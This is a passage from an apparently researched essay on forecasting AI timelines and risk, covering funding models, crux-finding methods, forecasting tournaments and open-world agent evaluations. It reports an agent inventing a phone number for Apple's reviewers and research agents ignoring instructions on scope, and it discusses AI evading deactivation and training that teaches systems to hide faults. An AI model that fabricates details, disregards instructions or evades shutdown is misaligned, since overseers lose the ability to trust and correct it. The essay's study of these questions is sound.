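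MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. By 2035 there would be more organisations to support, and funders might be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should tentatively plan for 2045, because their work matters only if no takeover happens, and avoiding one is more likely on longer timelines. A single forecast can therefore lead to three planning dates, depending on a person's resources and goals.

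Their numbers are much less reliable than this general point. On a scale where 1 is the best possible future, Taylor puts the value of the future in the 2027 scenario at 0.21 and MacAskill puts it at 0.044. They admit that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

They also point out that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would at least double over eight years and might grow sixfold, which could match or exceed the threefold advantage that Levin gives to early work. But a larger field would probably have fewer easy opportunities left, so six times the resources would not reduce the risk six times as much.

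### How fast to spend

A funder also has to decide how much to save for later. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), Michael Dickens modelled donors who could change their spending rate only once a decade. This kept the calculation manageable, but ten-year steps are too coarse to distinguish a forecast of 2027 from one of 2033. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Cook and Corlouer allow spending to change continuously.

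They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion, and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save. Research and influence together make up "preparedness". The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises, so extra preparation achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder chooses a schedule of spending that maximises

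U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here Q(t) is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t, and p(t) is the forecast, expressed as a probability density. Because some other disaster might make the work useless, the last term reduces the weight of later years by d, set at 2% a year.

Saving is attractive because money grows, by 20% a year at first and 8.5% later, and because spending faster brings diminishing returns. In the central case, doubling yearly research spending produces only 23% more new research. But influence has to be renewed, since half disappears in under three years, and it becomes more expensive as other people compete for it.

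The best average share of a funder's money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030 depends on both the median date for AGI and how hard it is to make AGI safe.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

At medium difficulty, moving the median from 2030 to 2040 cuts the best rate from 30% to 12%, but moving the median to 2050 cuts the rate only to 10%. Whether the median is 2030 or 2040 therefore matters much more to this funder than whether it is 2040 or 2050.

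If AGI is close, the difficulty of safety is a reason for the funder to spend quickly, because there won't be another chance. If AGI is far away, the same difficulty is a reason to save, because the funder is still on the flat early part of the curve and needs more money to reach the steep part.

Every rate in the table was higher than funders' actual spending rate, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3% a year. People with very different timelines could therefore have agreed in 2022 to spend faster, though not on how much faster. When Cook later varied nearly all the assumptions at random, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6% a year.

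The exact rates are not very reliable. The model has about forty adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The model assumes the funder can't delay AGI, and its equations don't explicitly include research that other people pay for. Cook and Corlouer consider this omission the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. Their estimate of the community's wealth also included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. In their model, a smaller fund or slower growth lowers the best spending rate.

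Funders who agree on timelines may still disagree about how much to save. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that MacAskill would have a large donor give away about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and recommends 30 to 50% instead. Both think that investments in AI could grow very fast. But Carol N expects the money available for philanthropy to grow even faster, because the people who will donate later already own such investments. If so, a donor who waits will be one of many, and the same sum will matter less.

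AI timelines can matter even to funders with no interest in AI. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* recommends making more grants that would still be useful if timelines are fairly short, and asking what would hold back the funder's field if science became much faster. A charity that promotes alternatives to meat might then spend less on laboratory research, which AI could speed up, and more on getting regulators to approve the products.

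### Takeoff speed and the choice of research

Two researchers who agree on when AGI will arrive may still choose different problems to work on because they disagree about takeoff. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect*, argues that if takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about a catastrophe will have to do most of the alignment research and should try to solve the technical problem themselves.

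If takeoff is slow, many of the faults we would see in AGI will appear in ordinary AI products years earlier, and companies will employ large numbers of people to fix them for commercial reasons. A researcher who worries about catastrophe should then try to predict which parts of the problem those people will neglect. For example, developers will probably use AI models to help check other models' answers even if safety researchers don't tell them to, so a safety researcher can contribute more by finding out where this method stops working.

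The forecasts imply different kinds of work, at least for an individual. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might spend the next three years developing a way to align AGI, while someone who expects a slow one might leave the basic method to industry and study that method's limits.

Critics doubt that a slow takeoff would expose the faults that matter most. Companies have a reason to fix the problems their customers notice, but training that removes visible problems may teach a system to hide the others. If so, researchers would have to work on hidden faults whether takeoff was fast or slow. Shlegeris replies that people's everyday experience of slightly misaligned systems, and perhaps some small disasters, would still make the danger more obvious. But the ways companies fix their products may not help much with AGI. A carmaker might correct a thousand separate errors in a self-driving car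 without learning anything that applies to a different kind of AI.

A slow takeoff may also give researchers less time than it seems. If takeoff lasts ten years and the necessary research takes eleven, they will finish too late unless they start at least a year before takeoff. Hiring more people may not help if each step depends on the previous one. Every developer able to build AGI would then have to accept the solution, which could also be slow, as scientists took decades to accept plate tectonics.

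## Choosing questions whose answers would separate the forecasts

A student choosing a research topic hears one expert predict a slow AI takeoff and another a fast one. She can't wait to see who is right, but she can ask which earlier events would help her decide between them. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. Many of the questions people argue about are not cruxes, so it is worth checking whether a question is one before spending years on it.

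### Asking both sides about the same question

Let U be the event in dispute, such as an AI catastrophe before 2100, and C a nearer event that might serve as the crux. We ask each forecaster how likely U is, how likely C is, and how likely U would be if C happened. The probability of U if C doesn't happen follows from those answers:

P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C))

For example, a forecaster might give U a 22.9% chance, C a 31.5% chance, and U a 30.5% chance if C happens. Her probability for U if C doesn't happen must then be (0.229 − 0.315 × 0.305) / 0.685, or 19.4%. The same arithmetic can reveal contradictions. Someone who gives U a 0.1% chance can't consistently give a 20% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%, because U would then be at least 0.2% likely.

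A question separates two forecasts best when the forecasters disagree about the answer but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether it has happened, they will nearly agree about the risk of extinction.

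Forecasters also need to agree on how to read "if C happens". A law requiring companies to test AI systems might lower the risk, but a government might pass it only because AI had become alarming. Most participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study seem to have treated each event as evidence about the world. A participant could therefore be more worried after such a law passed without thinking the law did any harm.

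### Scoring a question

Forecasting researchers use the name *value of information* for the amount by which a person expects an answer to change her own belief. In decision theory the same name means the expected gain from learning the answer before acting, which can be very different. To calculate the forecasters' version, we first measure how far a new probability a is from an old probability b:

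d(a, b) = a × log(a / b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) / (1 − b))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when a equals b and grows as they move apart. We then average it over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × d(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × d(P(U | not C), P(U))

This formula reproduces the scores that Rosenberg and colleagues publish when the logarithms are base 10. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives U a 20% chance and C a 35% chance. She would raise her forecast for U to 28% if C happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The value of information is then 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

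That number means little by itself, so they divide it by the score of a perfect question, one that would tell her whether U happens. For this forecaster the perfect score is 0.217, so the actual question achieves 2.1% of the maximum. The division matters when forecasters start from very different probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a change from 15% to 18%. But on the raw measure d, the change from 15% to 18% scores almost nine times as high. The change from 0.1% to 0.2% scores higher only after we divide each score by its maximum.

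A question about an event that would greatly change someone's forecast can still score low on value of information if she thinks the event almost impossible. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic's forecast would have risen from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the median sceptic gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so the question scored very low.

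The *value of discrimination* is the amount by which we should expect an answer to narrow the gap between two forecasters. To measure the gap between probabilities a and b, we add the divergence in both directions:

D = d(a, b) + d(b, a)

We also need one probability for C that represents both forecasters. To get it, we multiply their odds on C, take the square root, and turn the result back into a probability, w. Then

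VOD = D now − (w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if not C)

If the score is positive, we should expect the forecasters to disagree less once they know the answer, and the question is called a *convergent crux*. If it is negative, we should expect them to disagree more, and the question is called a *divergent crux*.

The formula implies that the value of discrimination can't be positive when both forecasters give C the same probability. Suppose both give C a 50% chance, and the answer would move one forecaster from 20% to either 30% or 10% but leave the other at 1%. The gap between them is 19 points now and would become 29 or 9, which still averages 19. A forecaster's average probability after the answer has to equal her probability now, so when both use the same weights, their averages can't move closer together. Two forecasts that are observationally equivalent until 2030 therefore have no convergent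 crux that we could settle before then.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues used these scores in a 2023 *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May, with eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had previously put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved them.

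The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions, which participants answered in about ten minutes each. They then produced four versions that were more careful and took about an hour each.

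The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of that fall had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

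The strongest convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

To see how much the answer would help, Rosenberg and colleagues scored all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. In the median pair, a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance, and Yael, from the concerned group, gave it 31.5%. Combining their odds gives 22%. Blake's and Yael's probabilities of catastrophe were as follows.

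| Answer | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, learning the answer should narrow the gap by 5.35%, from 22.7 to 21.48 points. The percentage comes from the logarithmic measure, and they appear to have applied it to 22.7 to get 21.48. Weighting the last two gaps in the table by 22% and 78% instead gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement remains.

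A "yes" would make both Blake and Yael more worried, but Yael much more so, which would widen their disagreement. A "no" would reassure Yael and hardly affect Blake, so all the expected narrowing comes from that answer. This question was still the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next best question was the top choice for only seven. It did not work for every pair, partly because some concerned participants would have found a "yes" reassuring. They thought it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

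The question that would push the groups furthest apart was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put it at one in a billion, would not change that estimate either way. Both expected the researchers to keep their views, so the gap would probably widen as Riley became more worried.

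That same question was the most informative for the concerned group among those with an answer by 2030. For the sceptics, the most informative was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Each group would therefore learn most by 2030 from a change of mind among people it already trusted. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that participants would treat such a change as a sign that surprising new evidence had appeared.

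### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer to agreeing when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes. These included extinction from AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The table shows each group's median probability that one of these would happen in a given period.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
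|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.) Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group gave a bad outcome a 40% chance and the sceptics gave it 30%. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

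Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, so the sceptics had to explain what would happen during the following 350 years. Some thought that important tasks would still need people, or that robots would lag behind software. Others thought society might decide not to use the technology, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but nobody would deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

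Agreement about the next thousand years doesn't help much with a decision due in 2029. Asking about the broader set of outcomes might help, because the two groups' forecasts for it are also closer before 2100. The concerned group's median for the broader set was less than five times the sceptics', a far smaller ratio than for existential catastrophe. Both groups should therefore support a precaution against all these outcomes if its action threshold is 5%. At the same threshold, they would disagree about a precaution that prevented only existential catastrophe.

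One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made a similar objection. He found the focus on extinction misleading because he thought an extremely bad outcome of some kind was perhaps five times as likely as extinction. So before looking for cruxes, we should check that U is the loss the decision is meant to prevent.

### Large changes of belief that don't affect a decision

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for the most informative question for each participant. They give two examples to show how much the answers could typically change someone's mind.

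| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a "yes" | 20% | 20% |
| Probability after a "yes" | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Probability after a "no" | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the maximum | about 5% | about 9.5% |

The concerned forecaster's question has over five times the value of information of the sceptic's. Suppose each is deciding whether to take a precaution that costs 1, and that fL (the share of the risk it removes, multiplied by the loss) is 100, so the action threshold is 1%. The concerned forecaster's probability would be far above that threshold after either answer, at 6.2% or 29.7%. She should take the precaution in both cases, so the answer has no value to her in the decision theorist's sense.

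The sceptic is exactly at the threshold, so without the answer she expects no net gain from acting. If she learns it first, she will act only after a "yes", when the precaution prevents an expected loss of 3.37 at a cost of 1. There is a 20% chance of this, so the answer is worth

0.2 × (3.37 − 1) ≈ 0.47

She should be willing to pay nearly half the cost of the precaution to get the answer, provided the precaution would still work if she took it afterward.

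The result reverses for a more expensive precaution. At a cost of 20, the sceptic should refuse it whatever she learns. Without the answer, the concerned forecaster should act and expect a gain of 25 − 20 = 5. If she can wait for the answer, she will act only after a "no", and her expected gain rises to 0.8 × (29.7 − 20) = 7.76. The answer is worth the difference, 2.76, to her. The concerned forecaster's question is useful for costs between 6.2 and 29.7, and the sceptic's for costs between 0.41 and 3.37. These ranges don't overlap, so no precaution with this value of fL makes both questions useful.

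The same check shows that the METR question would help Blake and Yael little with most decisions. If a precaution has an action threshold of 10%, Yael should take it and Blake should refuse it, whatever METR finds. But the answer could matter to someone who hasn't decided which of them to believe. A minister who finds them equally credible would put the risk at their average, about 11.6%, and take the precaution. A "yes" is about twice as likely on Yael's forecast as on Blake's, so it would raise the minister's confidence in Yael's forecast from 50% to 68% and her estimate of the risk to about 21%. A "no" would lower her confidence to 45% and her estimate to 9%, so she should refuse the precaution.

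If the precaution costs 10 and fL is still 100, the answer is worth about 0.9 to the minister and nothing to either forecaster. A question may therefore be worth answering for the person two experts advise, even if the answer can't settle the experts' disagreement.

### Finding questions with conditional trees

Most forecasting platforms publish questions that interest their users and let them choose which to answer, without looking for cruxes. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more deliberate method. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000.

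The interviewees then named events that would change this probability substantially. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either outright or if an earlier event had happened. Their responses form a branching diagram called a *conditional tree*, in which each branch has its own probability of extinction. The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters estimated how the answers to these questions would change their own forecasts.

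The researchers compared 13 of the interview questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among questions for 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

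The best question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively. It had 6.3% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Another good one was whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

The method seems better than choosing popular questions, but that is a low standard, since nobody had selected the popular ones for what they would reveal about extinction. All eight raters were superforecasters, who tend to be less worried than experts. The study found that superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. A question that scores well with superforecasters might therefore tell experts little. To find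 a convergent crux, the researchers would have had to collect answers from both groups and calculate the value of discrimination.

It can also be hard to know which way an answer should move a forecast. The experts in the study thought extinction more than twice as likely if a certain "warning shot" occurred than if it didn't. One reader was surprised, because a warning shot might also frighten governments into taking the risk seriously. Forecasters may disagree about whether that effect would outweigh the evidence of danger.

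The method also takes a lot of work, so its designers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, and perhaps using language models to help write or filter them.

### The 2022 tournament and its results so far

If nobody can find a good crux, we might trust whichever forecasters have been more accurate so far. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this idea with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The tournament rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

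By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
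| AI scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI scores on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result was two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended largely on the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so the evidence is much weaker than that. It also favours the experts' view of how fast AI improves, which is different from their view of how dangerous it will be.

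Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in climate technology, such as cheap green hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public but did not beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Participants' accuracy on near-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. So far, track records give us little reason to prefer either side's estimate for 2100. The test is limited because it covers only 38 questions, many of them not about AI.

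One of the questions due to be answered in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.1 to one.

### Why the disagreement has lasted

The concerned and sceptical participants in the 2023 study disagreed about plenty of near-term events, but many of these disagreements had no bearing on their main dispute. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the American government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the median sceptic gave 10%. They also disagreed about whether researchers would publish at least four examples of AI models that independently pursued instrumental subgoals (goals such as acquiring resources, which help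 with almost any other aim), with medians of 65% and 14%. Yet learning the answer to either question would not have changed the median forecast of catastrophe in either group.

A better version of the explanation is that we can't learn much about 2100 from events before 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues found some support for this. The concerned group would have learned more from finding out whether global growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070 than from any question for 2030. But that answer would probably not bring the groups closer to agreement. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four wouldn't have changed their forecasts. Those who expected less risk reasoned that people would have to control AI quite well to get so much economic benefit from it.

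Another explanation is that the groups have different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be very hard. They distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see real demonstrations of danger. The concerned group gave more weight to theory and started from the fact that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. If two people disagree about what counts as good evidence, they may interpret each new result differently for decades.

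The study gives this explanation some support. In a survey at the end, members of each group could summarise the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not why they still disagreed. The groups also trusted different authorities. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not have changed their forecasts if the researchers had become much less worried.

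In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament's results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that ideal reasoners should have moved closer to agreement during four months of discussion. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely about distant events because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These participants also overestimated other people's long-term forecasts of AI risk.

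Extreme forecasts for 2100 alone don't show bias, however. Someone who sincerely believes that the danger will begin only when AI surpasses humans should also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years. The overestimates are harder to explain this way because they concern other people's opinions, not AI.

People in other fields also often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. So the 2023 result may have more to do with how people argue than with AI.

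The third explanation is that the researchers asked the wrong questions. Most participants spent only ten minutes on each of the 33 short forecasts, and the conditional-trees study suggests that careful interviews can produce much better questions than the usual ones. The researchers also didn't ask what participants would believe if several surprising events happened together. Ten independent questions that each removed 5% of the remaining gap would together remove about 40% of it. The real total would probably be lower because cruxes overlap. For example, an AI that can evade shutdown is also more likely to write and deploy its own software.

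The Forecasting Research Institute doubts that any single question would resolve a large disagreement, because people who knew of such a question would already disagree less. This argument isn't conclusive, since Alice and Bob could know about their perfect crux and still have to wait until 2030 for the answer. But their crux works so well only because they disagree even more about growth by 2030 (1% and 44%) than about extinction (1% and 40%). Real forecasters who expect most of the danger much later are unlikely to have such a good crux.

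Even the best question in the study could have been worded more clearly. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong asked whether an AI could avoid deactivation just by starting new copies of itself when someone switched one off, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters and run there. The reader thought breaking into clusters would be much harder, comparable to work that would take a team of human engineers. If a sceptic and a concerned participant interpreted the question differently, they could still disagree about the answer after METR gave one in 2030.

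## Testing AI systems on tasks where the forecasts differ

Researchers can answer some questions about AI now, rather than in 2030, by giving an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) a task and seeing whether it succeeds. The result is evidence for one forecast over another only if the two gave it different probabilities.

Each forecaster should also say before the test what she would conclude from each possible result. Otherwise she can discount a success by saying the task was easier than it looked, or a failure by saying a better agent would have succeeded. Either objection may be true, but if she raises it before the test, the researchers can choose a harder task or build a better agent.

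### Why benchmark scores rarely help

In 2025, both camps thought AI might outscore human experts on every leading benchmark by 2027 or 2028. The rapid gains of 2026 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, are therefore only weak evidence for one camp over the other. The camps disagree about how well a high score predicts performance on real work.

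Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what AI systems can do. Researchers have to specify benchmark tasks so precisely that a computer can mark the answers. Developers can then train models on tasks of that kind, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do less precisely specified tasks. Scores can also be too low because an agent can't pass a website's check that its users are human, or because giving it enough computing time on hundreds of tasks would be too expensive.

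Sceptics and people who expect rapid progress can each explain away almost any score. A sceptic can attribute a high score to training on similar tasks, and someone who expects rapid progress can attribute a low one to a faulty website.

### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with *open-world evaluations*. In these, researchers give an agent one long, messy task, usually in the real world, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, and then read the record of what it did. Kapoor and colleagues founded CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such tests regularly. Its members include Narayanan, Kapoor, and researchers with quite different expectations about AI.

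In the first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The programming was easier than the rest of the work, which included publishing a privacy policy, preparing screenshots, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with the company's reviewers. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model operate a computer.

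The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, according to the version of the paper in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, and Apple approved it ten days later. The whole experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only about $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Someone had to help when the agent forgot where to find its login details, and it gave Apple's reviewers a phone number it had made up. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

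The success looks like evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI has to learn real-world tasks slowly, in the real world. But it is hard to say how strong the evidence is, because neither camp had published a probability of success and outsiders don't know whether Anthropic had trained the model on similar tasks. A single success also doesn't show how reliable an agent is, since even one that fails 80% of the time could pass a single test. The invented phone number is the kind of fault that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow adoption, since a company that deployed thousands of such agents would have to check for it every time.

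### Agents and unpublished research questions

CRUX later tested a task much closer to the main dispute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. They asked the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same problems, to grade the results as they would any other submission.

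One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web.

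The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Before seeing any results, twelve people, most of whom later became co-authors of the study, had predicted how the agents would do.

| Outcome | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original authors give a "weak accept" or better | Median chance of 30% | No |
| The agents find something that interests the original authors | Median chance of 60% | Yes, but only minor findings |
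| The agents take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| The agents get stuck in errors they cannot fix | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| The agents cherry-pick or manipulate results | 7 of 11 expected it | No sign of it |

The agents were better engineers than the respondents expected. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault without help. Their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours based on small experiments, and spent most of the remaining time arguing that no such alarm was possible.

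The agents also responded badly to criticism, adding caveats instead of starting again. The AI reviewer built into their set-up never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents ignored instructions about how long to explore and how many pages to write, and both stopped with over half their model budget unused.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own agent software. The model used better data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. OpenClaw, the program the earlier agents ran in, was therefore probably not the only cause of the failures, although a fault in it had forced those agents to restart several times.

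The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews, the survey answers and the records of one of the two main runs so that others can check their interpretation.

Two papers are a very small sample. Suppose one forecaster had given each paper a 30% chance of acceptance and another had given it 10%. If the results were independent, the first would have put the probability of two rejections at 0.7² = 0.49, and the second at 0.9² = 0.81. The likelihood ratio is 0.6, so someone who began equally confident in both forecasts would now give the first a 38% chance of being right. Twenty rejections out of twenty would favour the second by about 150 to 1.

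The study is also a less direct test between the two camps than it may seem. In AI 2027, AI masters coding first and the rest of research later, so failures of judgement in mid-2026 are consistent with the scenario. We would have learned more from an acceptance, because it would have surprised Narayanan and Kapoor. The same test will be more informative at the end of 2027, because by then AI has overtaken the best human researchers in the scenario. If progress keeps to that schedule and outsiders can test the best agents, those agents should have no trouble writing an acceptable paper.

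### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI 2027 predicts a self-reinforcing speed-up in AI research, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor predict that bottlenecks will persist. AI companies have published figures that seem to support AI 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page report on the model's capabilities and safety does not mention this. Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate on open-ended coding work, but a language model judged which attempts succeeded.

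Researchers can measure *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up someone's work, in several ways, and the results differ greatly.

| Estimate | Kind of work | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR's randomised trial with early-2025 tools | Open-source programming | Below 1 (AI slowed people down) |
| METR's later study | Programming | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Coding at Anthropic | 4 |
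| Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate | All the labour in AI research | 1.7 |

METR thinks its later figures are too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part in a study that might require them to work without it. Anthropic's staff may be too enthusiastic. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) therefore relies more on how quickly the survey figure is growing. It rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about three and a half times, from 0.25 to 3. This growth rate may still be roughly right if staff always exaggerate to the same degree, but it is too high if they become more enthusiastic with each new model.

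Kokotajlo's own estimates are more cautious. He puts current uplift at 2, thinks the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and expects full automation of coding when uplift reaches about 20. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. He gave these figures in August 2026, so full automation would come in May 2028.

The forecast date depends much more on whether uplift keeps growing than on the starting figure. With METR's lowest estimate of 1.04, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030, only two years later. On Kokotajlo's figures, coding uplift should be slightly above 6 by August 2027, and a randomised trial inside an AI company could check this. Narayanan and Kapoor have not published a rival figure, so the trial would test the two camps against each other only if they gave one beforehand.

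Even a very high coding uplift would not show that research as a whole was accelerating. If AI does a fraction a of the work in no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, research becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

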